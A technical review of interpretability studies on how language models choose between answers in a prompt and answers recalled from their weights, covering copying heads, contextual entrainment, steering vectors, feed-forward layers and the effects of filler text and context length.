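A model can attend heavily to the context answer without copying it. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The context answer (here, Google) beat the prior answer (Apple) in 96% of cases in GPT-2 small and about 70% in Pythia-6.9B.

The heads that favoured "Google" attended strongly to that word in the first sentence. The heads that favoured "Apple" also attended to "Google", but they lowered the logit of "Google" and did little to raise that of "Apple". In GPT-2 small, two heads accounted for most of this reduction. Removing both reduced how often the prior answer won, from 4.13% of cases to 0.65%.

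Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention to the context answer by five, and did the same with three heads in Pythia. The prior answer won in 50% of cases in both models. More attention to the false context answer made the models less likely to repeat it, so attention weights alone cannot show that a model is copying.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in both models but found that they depend heavily on the prompts:

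- Only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small met the original study's condition that the model gives the correct answer closed-book. The later study filtered the prompts again.
- Over half of the prompts were about vehicles or computers, and most product names in these groups begin with the maker's name, as in "Nintendo DS Lite". A model can copy the prior answer from such a name without recalling anything.
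- Rewriting the second sentence as a question raised the prior answer's share in GPT-2 small from 5% to 49.8%. Changing the two heads had raised it to 46%, so a change of wording worked about as well.
- In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, changing the most influential heads raised the prior answer's share only from 15% to 22%.

The weak result in Llama could mean that larger models spread the work over more heads, or that the method failed to find the right ones. Dotsinski and colleagues note that reading logits from the middle of a network may be unreliable in larger models.

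#### Removing memory heads and context heads

Jin and colleagues provide the broadest evidence that attention heads control the outcome. Their context heads correspond to the in-context heads of Yu and colleagues. To score a head, they replaced the context answer in the prompt with an unknown-word token and recorded the head's output. They put that output into a run on the original prompt, held the other heads fixed, and measured the change in the answer. They used these scores to choose which heads to remove.

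Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, removing attention heads that worked against the prior answer raised that answer's average share from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing heads that worked against the context answer raised that answer's share from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads found with questions about capitals also had an effect on other subjects, though a smaller one. In Llama-2 7B, it raised the prior answer's share from 18.8% to 73.7% on questions about official languages.

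The same approach helped less with real retrieved text. Jin and colleagues gave models five passages for each of 1,000 search questions, at least one of them relevant. Removing the heads that hindered use of the passages improved the rate of correct answers by 6.2% on average.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that removing a head also removes anything else it does. Their test of blocked attention addresses the causal claim more directly, because it leaves the heads and the passage in place. When GPT-2 XL gave its prior answer, blocking the last token's attention to the context answer made the prior answer even more likely, so that attention had been lowering the prior answer's probability. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) adds support from a task with no competing prior answer, in which a 2-billion-parameter model had to find one fact in a long text. When the researchers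 blocked attention to that fact's tokens while the model was answering, accuracy fell to 3.7% or less.

#### Heads that change roles

In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) showed that an attention head's role can change. They asked Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, questions about capitals, and compared the effect of a single false sentence with that of a coherent paragraph supporting the same kind of false answer. The table covers the four heads with the largest average effect after a single sentence, and shows how removing each one changed the probability of the context answer.

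| Head (layer, number) | Change after one false sentence | Change after a false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Two of the four heads had opposite effects in the two conditions, although the questions in both were about capitals. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a head works on whatever earlier layers have written to the residual stream, so a different passage can change what the head does.

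The effects of removing attention heads were also not additive. After a false paragraph, the prior answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the head with the largest individual effect raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14, even though removing any one of those heads alone increased the probability.

Larger parts of the model showed a similar pattern. Removing almost any attention or feed-forward block lowered the prior answer's probability when the model answered closed-book, but raised it when the model had read a false paragraph. Removing a component can therefore raise the prior answer's probability by disrupting the model's use of the paragraph, even if that component has no special role in choosing between sources.

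Li and colleagues used these findings to build a more reliable intervention. It selects only heads whose effects have the same direction in every type of conflict, saves their outputs from one run, and adds scaled copies in a second run. This restored most of the model's prior answers even when the prompt contained a coherent false paragraph. Attention heads can therefore control the answer in harder cases too, but labels such as "memory head" hold only for the prompts used to test them.

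### Does it explain irrelevant text?

The conflict studies do not settle this, because their false statements were about the subject of the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) began a different line of work with *Llama See, Llama Do*. They found that a token becomes more likely as an answer merely because it has appeared earlier in the prompt, an effect they named contextual entrainment.

Niu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models on simple factual questions. Before each question, they placed a true statement about something similar, a true statement on an unrelated topic, a false statement about something similar, or a single random word, such as "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes. The logit of the added word rose in every model and every condition. Its probability usually started between 0.00001 and 0.001 and grew 10 to 100 times. False statements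 had a stronger effect than true ones.

When a token reappears in the prompt, induction heads raise the logit of the token that followed it earlier. Entrainment does not need a token to reappear, so it can occur when the passage and the question share no wording.

#### How entrainment can shift a prior

In the tests of Niu and colleagues on capitals, a distracting statement raised the average logit of the wrong city in Llama-3.1-8B from 8.75 to 12.99, an increase of 4.24. If nothing else changed, that would multiply the city's odds by e^4.24, or about 69. The effect on the prior answer depends on how likely the two answers were to begin with:

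- If the prior answer has a probability of 0.90 and the distracting word 0.0001, the prior answer falls only to about 0.89.
- If the prior answer has a probability of 0.40 and the distracting word 0.02, the prior answer falls to about 0.17 and the distracting word rises to about 0.59.

Entrainment could therefore overturn a weak prior without any relevant evidence while leaving a strong one almost intact, which fits the finding that well-known facts are harder to override. A word's probability may also rise greatly without changing the model's answer. In the same tests, the correct capital's logit also rose, from 19.51 to 20.68, but its lead over the distracting city shrank from 10.76 to 7.69. At these averages, the odds between the two cities fell from about 47,000 to 1 to about 2,200 to 1, and the correct capital was still the model's top choice.

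Entrainment can also occur without the stored fact becoming harder to recall. Unrelated statements and random words lowered the correct answer's logit only slightly, and not at all in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Related statements sometimes helped by making the question clearer. After a sentence about the main language of Russia, Llama-3.1-8B was more likely to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "Spanish" than with "love" or "football".

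#### Switching off the entrainment heads

Niu and colleagues searched for the smallest set of attention heads whose removal would widen the gap between the correct and distracting answers. For capital cities, they found 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. With these heads turned off, the distracting city's average rank among possible next tokens dropped from about 38th to about 1,290th, close to its rank without the distracting statement. The model's performance on other tasks changed little.

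Earlier work found different attention heads for different kinds of fact and concluded that entrainment heads are specific to each relation. Zheng and Shi (2026) qualified this conclusion in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, which tested 19 kinds of relation in the same model. Their prompts began with a true but unhelpful statement, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They kept the cases in which this statement reduced the correct answer's lead by at least 0.5 logits, about three-quarters of the total.

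Removing 80 heads found with a mixture of relations restored 146% of the lost lead on average. Removing sets of 80 heads found separately for each relation restored 140%, which means the relations share many of the important heads. Both figures exceed 100%, so removing the heads did more than undo the distraction, and the recovery overstates how much these heads contributed to the original loss.

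Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, connected entrainment to accuracy. They gave models a true but irrelevant sentence, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo's country. Average accuracy across base and instruction-tuned versions of three models fell from 74.1% to 55.9%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.4% to 44.7% without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and from 79.2% to 73.0% with it. But tuning hardly changed the extra probability that Llama gave to the sentence in its prompt, so entrainment of similar strength can cause very different losses in accuracy.

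Switching off a shared set of 2% to 4% of attention heads roughly halved entrainment, while switching off the same number of random heads had almost no effect. The effect on accuracy was less uniform. On a separate set of test questions, the irrelevant sentence lowered average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%, and switching off the shared heads raised it to 64.5%, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. The instruction-tuned Llama fell from 82.8% to 77.7% and recovered almost completely, to 82.2%. The base version of Gemma-2-9B fell from 61.5% to 7.8% and recovered only to 9.3%, which was no better than with random heads off.

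Liu and Chu also switched off a separate set of heads for each relation. This removed nearly all of the entrainment but raised average accuracy by only 1.4 points. It also lowered closed-book accuracy, which may have hidden part of the benefit. Even so, something besides entrainment must account for much of the loss in the base models.

#### Model size and abstention

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that entrainment weakened with model size for false statements but strengthened for random words. From the smallest Cerebras-GPT model (111 million parameters) to the largest (13 billion), the logit gain of a wrong answer in a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while that of a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The Pythia models showed the same trends. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns and at filtering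 out claims that conflict with their knowledge. They did not examine any attention heads, so this is an interpretation of the outputs. The decline for false statements also can't be extended to current commercial models, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed a lone false sentence almost every time.

Models' responses to irrelevant text limit the copying explanation more firmly. Copying fits the behaviour of Llama2-7B, which usually took its answer from the irrelevant passage, but not that of GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models, which often chose "unknown", an answer a model cannot copy from a passage about something else. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) also reports abstentions in all 147 runs with off-topic passages and an instruction to answer only from the context. Attention must still carry the instruction and the passage's content to the final position, but something other than copying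 must produce the abstention.

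## Weaker recall from the model's weights

Copying does not explain abstentions or wrong answers that appear nowhere in the prompt. The passage may instead weaken recall and so lower the prior answer's logit. There is less evidence for this than for copying. Experimenters have restored suppressed answers while the passage stayed in the prompt, so the model can still access the facts. But they have rarely compared how far recall progresses with and without the passage, and only that comparison can show that recall weakened.

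### Three ways recall can lose

A passage could make the prior answer lose in three ways:

- Recall never starts: feed-forward layers fail to add the fact at the subject's tokens, or attention heads fail to carry it to the final position, so the prior answer's logit never rises there.
- Recall starts, but later layers damp it: the logit rises in the middle of the network and then falls again.
- Recall runs in full, but copying outvotes it: the logit ends as high as it does closed-book, while the context answer's logit ends higher.

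Telling these apart requires mechanistic access. The usual tool is the logit lens, which converts the residual stream into logits after an intermediate layer instead of after the last one. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, write it as:

LogitLens(x_l) = LayerNorm(x_l) · W_U

Here x_l is the residual stream after layer l, LayerNorm is the model's rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that produces the final logits. The table shows invented readings at the final position of a 32-layer model for the question about the burning guitar and a passage that credits it to Pete Townshend.

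| Case | Hendrix, layer 16 | Hendrix, layer 24 | Hendrix, layer 32 | Townshend, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 6 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| Recall never starts | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Later layers damp recall | 6 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| Copying outvotes recall | 6 | 12 | 14 | 19 |

With the passage, Townshend's final logit is 5 higher than Hendrix's in all three cases, so the log-odds between the two names are the same. The reading of 12 after layer 24 distinguishes damping from recall that never started. If the final reading for Hendrix is unchanged, the mechanism is outvoting.

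An experimenter can also split the prior answer's logit into contributions from each attention head and feed-forward layer. If recall never starts, the components that supply the fact when there is no retrieved text contribute little. If recall starts but later layers damp it, those layers make negative contributions.

A fall in one logit is meaningful only relative to a reference, such as the average logit of unrelated answers, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the output unchanged. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that the lens clearly separates the two answers only in the second half of the network, so a flat reading in earlier layers does not show that recall has failed. A head that widens the prior answer's lead may be doing something other than recall. Ortu and colleagues found heads that do so mainly by lowering the context answer's logit, and *Tracing Facts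 or just Copies?* (2025) examines whether such heads suppress false answers or copying in general.

In tests by Niu and colleagues, the added word's logit rose while the correct answer's hardly fell. This is the closest existing measurement for irrelevant text, and it favours outvoting over weaker recall.

Damping does occur, but the best count of it comes from cases where the retrieved answer lost, rather than the memorised one. In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) applied the logit lens to 500 questions on which a model's stored knowledge conflicted with the retrieved evidence. In 282 of them, the correct answer ranked first at some layer and then lost that rank, at the last layer in 128 cases and earlier in 154. Ma and colleagues attribute this to feed-forward layers that overwrite the passage's answer with a memorised one. But in their own example, the model was asked how many episodes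 season 5 of a television series had and answered 5, which it could have copied from the question instead of recalling it.

### A relevance check in an older model

Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied Atlas, an older system whose language model and retriever were trained together. They kept only the questions that Atlas answered correctly both with and without a passage. They replaced the correct answer in a one-sentence passage with a wrong answer of the same type, and measured Y, the log-odds of the wrong answer against the correct one.

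Researchers used causal mediation analysis, moving activations from the run with the wrong answer into the run with the original passage. Only activations at the answer's tokens changed the outcome, Y, much, as expected if the model was copying.

In a second experiment, Farahani and Johansson kept the wrong answer in the passage but added noise to the passage's subject or to the words expressing the relation, such as "capital of". They then restored one activation at a time. In early layers, restoring activations at the subject or relation tokens moved Atlas towards the wrong answer. In later layers, restoring those at the answer tokens had this effect instead. They conclude that Atlas first assesses whether the passage is relevant and copies from it only if it is. Results were similar with passages from Atlas's own retriever.

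The check was crude. When a sentence said that Milan became the capital of Sweden in 1634, Atlas named Milan as Sweden's capital with probability 0.95. When the sentence said Italy instead of Sweden, Atlas answered Stockholm with probability 0.64. But when a sentence said only that Milan became well known in Sweden, Atlas again answered Milan, with probability 0.98.

Such a check could determine whether recall happens, but Y cannot show that it does, because Y rises in the same way whether support for the wrong answer increases or support for the correct one decreases. Farahani and Johansson also caution that models trained without a retriever may assess relevance differently.

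### Steering between copying and recall

In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) tested newer models of that kind and tried to control the choice directly with a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

The researchers made a dataset of 7,642 items covering 27 relations, such as a place's continent or a person's employer. Each item pairs a question with two sentences of 12 to 16 words, one relevant to the question and one irrelevant, that contain the same wrong answer. For example, one question asks which continent Elkhorn Ridge is in. The correct answer is Antarctica, but the relevant sentence places the ridge in the Americas. The irrelevant sentence mentions the Americas as a source of seeds for gardeners and leaves out the ridge. Because both sentences contain the wrong answer, any difference in their effects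 on the model should reflect relevance and not just the presence of a word.

The steering vector v is the difference between the average activations in the two conditions, and steering adds a multiple of it:

v = mean activation with irrelevant sentences − mean activation with relevant sentences

h′ = h + α · v

Here h is the activation at the chosen tokens and α sets the strength. Farahani and colleagues computed a separate vector for each layer and each of three positions: the subject, the wrong answer and the last token. A positive α pushes the model towards the state associated with an irrelevant sentence, where it should rely on recall, and a negative α pushes it towards copying.

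They tested three instruction-tuned models. Gemma2-2B and OLMo-2-1B process the whole prompt from left to right, while T5Gemma-2B has a separate encoder that reads the prompt before a decoder writes the answer. The questions came from PopQA and EntityQuestions, another set of simple factual questions. The researchers kept only those for which a model could produce both the correct answer from its weights and the wrong answer from a passage.

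In the test of restoring recall, the prompt contained a confident false statement. Without steering, the models almost never gave the correct answer. Steering with α = 30 at the tokens of the wrong answer, in an early layer, restored many correct answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best layer.

| Model | PopQA, question first | PopQA, passage first | EntityQuestions, question first | EntityQuestions, passage first |
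|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66 | 54 | 53 | 43 |
| T5Gemma-2B | 74 | 70 | 74 | 68 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 25 | 52 | 36 | 54 |

The paper also gives 42% instead of 53% for Gemma, and 73% instead of 74% for T5Gemma on PopQA. Farahani and colleagues suggest that OLMo's weak results may be due to its smaller size. That explanation doesn't fit the passage-first columns, where OLMo roughly matches Gemma on PopQA and beats it on EntityQuestions.

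#### Why copying seems easier to induce

For the reverse test, the prompt mentioned the wrong answer only vaguely, for example as an entry in official logs. The models would normally answer from their weights despite such a sentence. Steering with α = −3 made them copy the wrong answer more often at all three positions. It hardly raised perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is and rises sharply when output becomes garbled.

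Steering restored recall only at the tokens of the wrong answer, where it required α = 30 and raised perplexity sharply. Steering at the subject or the last token reduced copying but did not bring back the prior answer. Farahani and colleagues therefore conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall.

"Easier" here refers to the strength of the push and its side effects, not to the success rate. With the question first, copying on PopQA peaked at 34% in Gemma, 46% in T5Gemma and 15% in OLMo, all below the corresponding rates for recall. With the passage first, the peaks were 3%, 21% and 8%. The paper's main text seems to assign some of the question-first figures to recall before steering, so the comparison between copying and recall is uncertain. The values 3 and 30 are also not directly comparable, because the two tests steered different layers in the two larger models and the vector's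 length varies by layer.

#### What happened inside the model

In Gemma, steering at the wrong answer's tokens made later layers attend less to those tokens and more to the question's subject. The prior answer then overtook the wrong one. Feed-forward layers contributed only slightly more after this shift, and the increase was statistically weak.

This pattern is consistent with recalled information reaching the final position only after attention returned to the subject. However, some other token must gain attention whenever the wrong answer loses it. If recall had been complete and copying had merely outweighed it, intervening at the last token to reduce copying should have uncovered the prior answer. It did not, although an intervention that strong may also have damaged recall.

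### Natural cause or sufficient lever?

Successful steering proves that adding α · v is enough to bring back a prior answer, but the passage may have suppressed that answer in some way other than by moving activations along v.

The size of α gives a reason for doubt. At α = 1, steering adds the average difference between an irrelevant and a relevant sentence, and Farahani and colleagues found this too weak to change the models' behaviour. Restoring recall took 30 times that difference. Steering may need a larger α because it changes only a few tokens in one layer, whereas a real passage changes many layers and tokens at once, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

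*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows, more generally, that infinitely many directions at a layer can produce equivalent behaviour, because many changes to an activation have no effect on the output. Finding a steering vector that works therefore does not establish which direction the model normally uses.

When steering fails to restore a prior answer, the result is equally hard to interpret, because the experimenter may have picked the wrong layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested 24 binary concepts in five models and found that steering worked best where the logit lens could already decode the concept. In versions of Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B, steering at the layer chosen this way redirected the output, while steering at the middle layer had no effect.

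Evidence for a natural cause would have to come from unsteered runs. In those runs, the passage should move activations along v, the size of that movement should predict which prior answers the model loses, and cancelling only that movement should restore them. The prompt would also need to vary, because Farahani and colleagues told their models to copy the shortest exact answer from the passage if there was one, to use their own knowledge otherwise, and never to say "don't know". They acknowledge that this instruction may have shaped the choice they measured. Because it also ruled out abstention, the study cannot explain why models abstain.

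### One direction that sets reliance on context

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, came closer to a natural cause. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the same false statement and question twice, instructing it once to ignore the context and once to use only the context. They fine-tuned the model to obey both instructions, and counted an item as correct only if the model gave the right answer under each.

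Moving the outputs of the attention blocks in layers 12 to 16 from one run to the other, at the last token only, was enough to switch the answer. The researchers then trained a single direction u, of length one, in the residual stream after layer 16. To steer, they removed whatever the activation already had along u and put in a fixed amount c:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + c · u

With c = 6 the model followed the context, and with c = −6 it answered from its weights. When steered without any instruction, it got 83% of items right under both settings, compared with 95% for the unsteered model with instructions. Steering along the same direction in the instruction-tuned model before this extra training gave 73%, so the fine-tuning had not created the direction. In the base model, steering failed completely when the prompt contained no examples but worked well when it contained ten. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral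 7B have similar directions of their own.

The activation along u also changed in unsteered runs. Versions of the model that followed the instructions better had a larger difference in u · h between the two instructions (correlation 0.908). The 2026 steering study did not report this kind of natural variation for its vector. But this result shows how an instruction changes the answer, and a passage without an instruction might not act through the same direction.

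The order in which layers act bears on whether recall starts. When Minder and colleagues switched the model from its prior answer to the context answer, the context answer's probability stayed low until after layer 24. They infer that layers 12 to 16 record which source to use, and that later layers, especially layer 24, load the matching answer. If so, the answer from the other source never reaches the final position. The fact might still be present at the subject's tokens, since the experiment changed only the last token. They also search for later attention layers that push the desired answer back down, so their method allows for damping too.

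### Feed-forward layers and answers that ignore the passage

A passage might also suppress a prior answer by reducing what the feed-forward layers add. Two studies examined these layers with passages in the prompt, but both investigated why answers fail to reflect an accurate passage.

Sun and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B's responses to accurate passages and compared truthful responses with those that contradicted the passage or lacked support in it. To measure stored knowledge, they applied the logit lens just before and just after each feed-forward layer and computed the distance between the two distributions:

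Parametric Knowledge Score = JSD(softmax(LogitLens(before)), softmax(LogitLens(after)))

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In the later layers, the score was higher for responses that strayed from the passage. A second score, which measured use of the passage, was lower for those responses in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. Further analysis suggested that the heads usually attended to the right text but that the model lost the information afterwards.

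The researchers then amplified the suspect feed-forward layers and separately added noise to the attention scores of heads that copy. Each change lowered the likelihood of truthful responses more than the same change to other components did. This supports a causal role for these layers but doesn't establish that they were adding stored facts, because the score reflects any change in the distribution, including one that strengthens a copied answer. In Atlas, Farahani and Johansson found that feed-forward layers helped pass copied answers to the output.

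Huang, Liu and colleagues (*ParamMute*, 2025) measured how many units were active in each feed-forward layer of Llama-3-8B. Layers 20 to 29 were more active for answers that conflicted with the passage. The conflict labels came from the model's closed-book answers, so this comparison partly separates questions it had answered wrongly from those it had answered correctly. They switched off the eight layers with the largest difference in activity and fine-tuned the model to rely on passages. The table shows how often its output then matched its conflicting closed-book answer, averaged over six question sets.

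| Change to the model | Output matches the closed-book answer |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 7.0% |
| Eight selected feed-forward layers off, no fine-tuning | 6.3% |
| Both | 6.2% |
| Fine-tuning, with attention layers off instead | 6.8% |
| Fine-tuning, with random feed-forward layers off instead | 7.2% |

Switching off the selected layers therefore reduces reliance on stored answers, but only slightly more than switching off attention does. It also makes the model worse at using passages. With a passage, the perplexity of the correct answer rose from 7 to 47 before fine-tuning repaired the damage. Without one, it rose from 28 to 262. The layers evidently help the model answer both from memory and from a passage. Huang and colleagues show that an experimenter can weaken recall by turning these layers down, but not whether a passage does the same.

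### Does ReDeEP explain suppression of the prior?

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* states that the mere presence of context suppresses stored knowledge, and cites *ReDeEP* for the mechanism. *ReDeEP* names two causes: copying heads fail to retain the passage's content, and feed-forward layers overwrite that content with stored knowledge. Both would make a model follow the passage less and keep its prior answer more often, which is the opposite of suppression, so the citation cannot support the claim.

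*ReDeEP* does contain one comparison that is consistent with suppression of the prior. When Llama-2-7B knew the truthful answer and gave it, the copying heads made more use of the passage and the late feed-forward layers added less than in responses that strayed from the passage. But the passages were accurate, so the model had no reason to abandon a correct prior answer, and the comparison did not include closed-book runs. *Three Regimes* collected only the models' answers through APIs, so it cannot fill that gap. Its behavioural results do not depend on the citation, but they do not explain the mechanism.

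## Context length, position and filler text

A passage on any subject could also weaken recall by making the prompt longer. The extra tokens take some attention away from the question (dilution) and change the distances between parts of the prompt. A very long prompt may also make a model perform worse in general. Researchers test these effects with neutral filler text. The results depend heavily on whether an experiment measures the loss of a prior answer or the loss of evidence supplied in the prompt.

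### How much attention does filler take?

Because attention heads set their weights with softmax, a token with raw score s* receives this share of a head's attention:

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ_j exp(s_j))

The sum runs over all the other tokens. Suppose a piece of evidence has a score of 5. It gets 148.4 / (148.4 + 6.7), or 0.96, of the attention among 1,000 filler tokens that each score −5, but only 0.20 among four other tokens that also score 5.

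In this example, one rival takes as much attention as e^10 filler tokens, or about 22,000. Even so, 32,000 filler tokens would cut the share to 0.41. The effect of length therefore depends on how low the head scores the filler.

*BEE-RAG* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies the dilution account to retrieval. It assumes that attention scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, regardless of what the tokens mean. The entropy of the weights on n tokens is then about ln(n) − 0.5, so it rises by about 0.69 each time the prompt doubles in length, and attention keeps spreading out. A head that scores filler far below the evidence would spread its attention much more slowly.

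Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, count only "effective distractors", whose scores have a real chance of approaching the evidence's score. Each one adds another chance that a distractor outscores the evidence. Their theory assumes that distractor scores vary randomly around zero with standard deviation σ, and that the evidence score never exceeds γ. If the language model always answers wrongly when the evidence gets less than half of the attention, its accuracy with N distractors is at most Φ(γ/σ)^N, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With γ = 3σ, the limit is 87% for 100 distractors and 26% for 1,000. Raising the evidence score to about 3.6σ would restore the 87% limit for 1,000 distractors. A long stretch of unrelated filler may add few effective distractors, so the theory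 doesn't predict that length alone does much harm.

### Which answer should dilution favour?

Dilution reduces attention to the passage as well as to the question. Within one head, the ratio of the weights on two tokens is exp(s_1 − s_2), because both weights have the same softmax denominator. If a head gives a score of 4 to the subject of the question and 5 to "Townshend" in a false passage, the subject gets 0.37 times as much attention as "Townshend", with or without filler.

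Filler that does not change these scores therefore gives the context answer no advantage. It could help the prior answer slightly, because copying depends entirely on attention, while part of recall happens in the feed-forward layers. But recall still needs attention to carry the fact to the final position, and it may use different heads from copying. Dilution could therefore favour either answer, depending on which set of heads gives filler higher scores.

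If the prompt contains only irrelevant text, dilution could weaken recall by reducing attention to the question. This should flatten the distribution over answers more than it favours any one wrong answer. Dilution also doesn't explain why a model would abstain.

Many current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which makes the attention score between two tokens depend on the distance between them. Filler between a passage and the question therefore changes the scores as well as the sum. Ghaffari and colleagues describe a failure called position aliasing, in which two distant positions contribute so similarly to the score that an attention head can't distinguish the evidence from a distractor. Training may also have included few examples of very long distances. These effects could weaken the influence of the passage, the question or both, depending on where the filler is.

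### Losing evidence that is in the prompt

Most experiments on length put the needed information in the prompt and test whether the model can still use it. A failure in these experiments is a failure to use the prompt, not the loss of a prior answer. It can show how added text affects attention, but if the same effect stopped a model from using a false passage, the model would return to its prior answer.

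#### Essays, whitespace and masked filler

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) split short problems into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The tasks were adding three of 50 listed variables, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and writing code (HumanEval). The filler was essays, whitespace or masked tokens. A model cannot attend to masked tokens, but they still shift the positions of later tokens.

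In separate runs, the researchers asked the models to recite the evidence and the question, and counted only exact copies as successes. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 30,000 filler tokens. All columns after the first two show changes in percentage points.

| Task | Accuracy without filler (%) | Accuracy, essays | Accuracy, whitespace | Accuracy, masked filler | Exact recitation, essays |
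|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 96.0 | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −17.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.8 | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −10.1 |
| MMLU | 63.2 | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −10.8 |

With filler added, the model still recited 97% of the MMLU problems exactly, the same rate as without it, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. The phrase "perfect retrieval" fits this result better than those on the other tasks, where recitation fell by 10 to 17 points. A model that can recite the evidence when asked may still fail to use it when answering.

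Masked filler receives no attention, so dilution cannot explain the losses in that column, but the distance between the evidence and the question could. To test this, Du and colleagues put the whitespace before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, Llama still lost 7 to 20 points and Mistral-7B lost 8 to 17.

Du and colleagues conclude that length alone is harmful, but each test rules out one explanation and leaves another open. The losses with masked filler may come from distance. In the second test, the model could attend to the whitespace, so those losses may come from diluted attention or from the oddity of thousands of spaces.

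Larger commercial models of the time mostly lost less. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any task and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on GSM8K, but Claude lost 67.6 on MMLU. Claude's reported scores for variable sums match its HumanEval scores at every length, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying error.

Of the four tasks, MMLU comes closest to testing the prior, because its questions require knowledge that the prompt doesn't supply. The "evidence" in MMLU is the text of the exam question. A lower score could therefore mean that the model recalled less, or that it failed to connect the question with the answer options after the filler.

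#### Neutral filler and rival statements

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested length and competition separately on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. Around the statement, Liu put one of two kinds of text, with the length and the position of the evidence held fixed:

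- Neutral filler consisted of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence.
- Competing text consisted of statements in the same form about randomly chosen nouns. Some of them gave the river a different code.

Liu defined loss as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the correct code's probability fell, measured in nats. For Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, the median loss was 0.004 nats with random numbers, or less than half a percent of the probability. With competing text it was 4.76 nats, a fall by a factor of about 117. From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 0.96 to 1.00 with neutral filler and 0.11 to 0.21 with competing text. Neutral filler also caused little loss in three of the other four models, in tests of up to 4,000 tokens. The exception, OLMo-2-1B, lost 0.57 nats at 2,048 tokens.

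Nearly all the loss came from statements that gave the river another code. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the average loss across the five models was 0.02 to 0.34 nats with no such statement and 1.38 to 3.24 nats with at least one. Statements that shared only the form had little effect.

Part of this loss is unavoidable. If a prompt gives the river two codes and nothing marks one as correct, even a perfect model can only guess, which gives a loss of ln(2) = 0.69 nats. With k different rival codes, the loss from guessing is ln(k + 1). The table compares this unavoidable loss with Liu's measurements for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

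| Rival codes | Measured loss (nats) | Cost of guessing evenly (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |

Guessing accounts for about half of the loss here. At 32,768 tokens, the prompts contained 50.5 rivals on average, so guessing would produce a loss of about 3.9 nats, which is most of the measured 4.76. The experiment shows convincingly that neutral filler does little harm in this task, but it overstates how badly the models handle competition.

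#### Does attention predict the loss?

Liu also measured how much attention the evidence received from the eight heads in each model that attended to it most in a short prompt. These heads gave the evidence 51% to 77% of their attention in short prompts and 17% to 31% when the prompt included competing text. Across 126,473 trials of up to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of 1/a* explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the prompt's length explained 2% to 8%.

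In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the evidence's share fell to about 0.35, and then rose steeply. A model's answers may therefore not change until the evidence has been diluted a good deal, so an experimenter who sees no effect from a short filler can't assume that a longer one is harmless.

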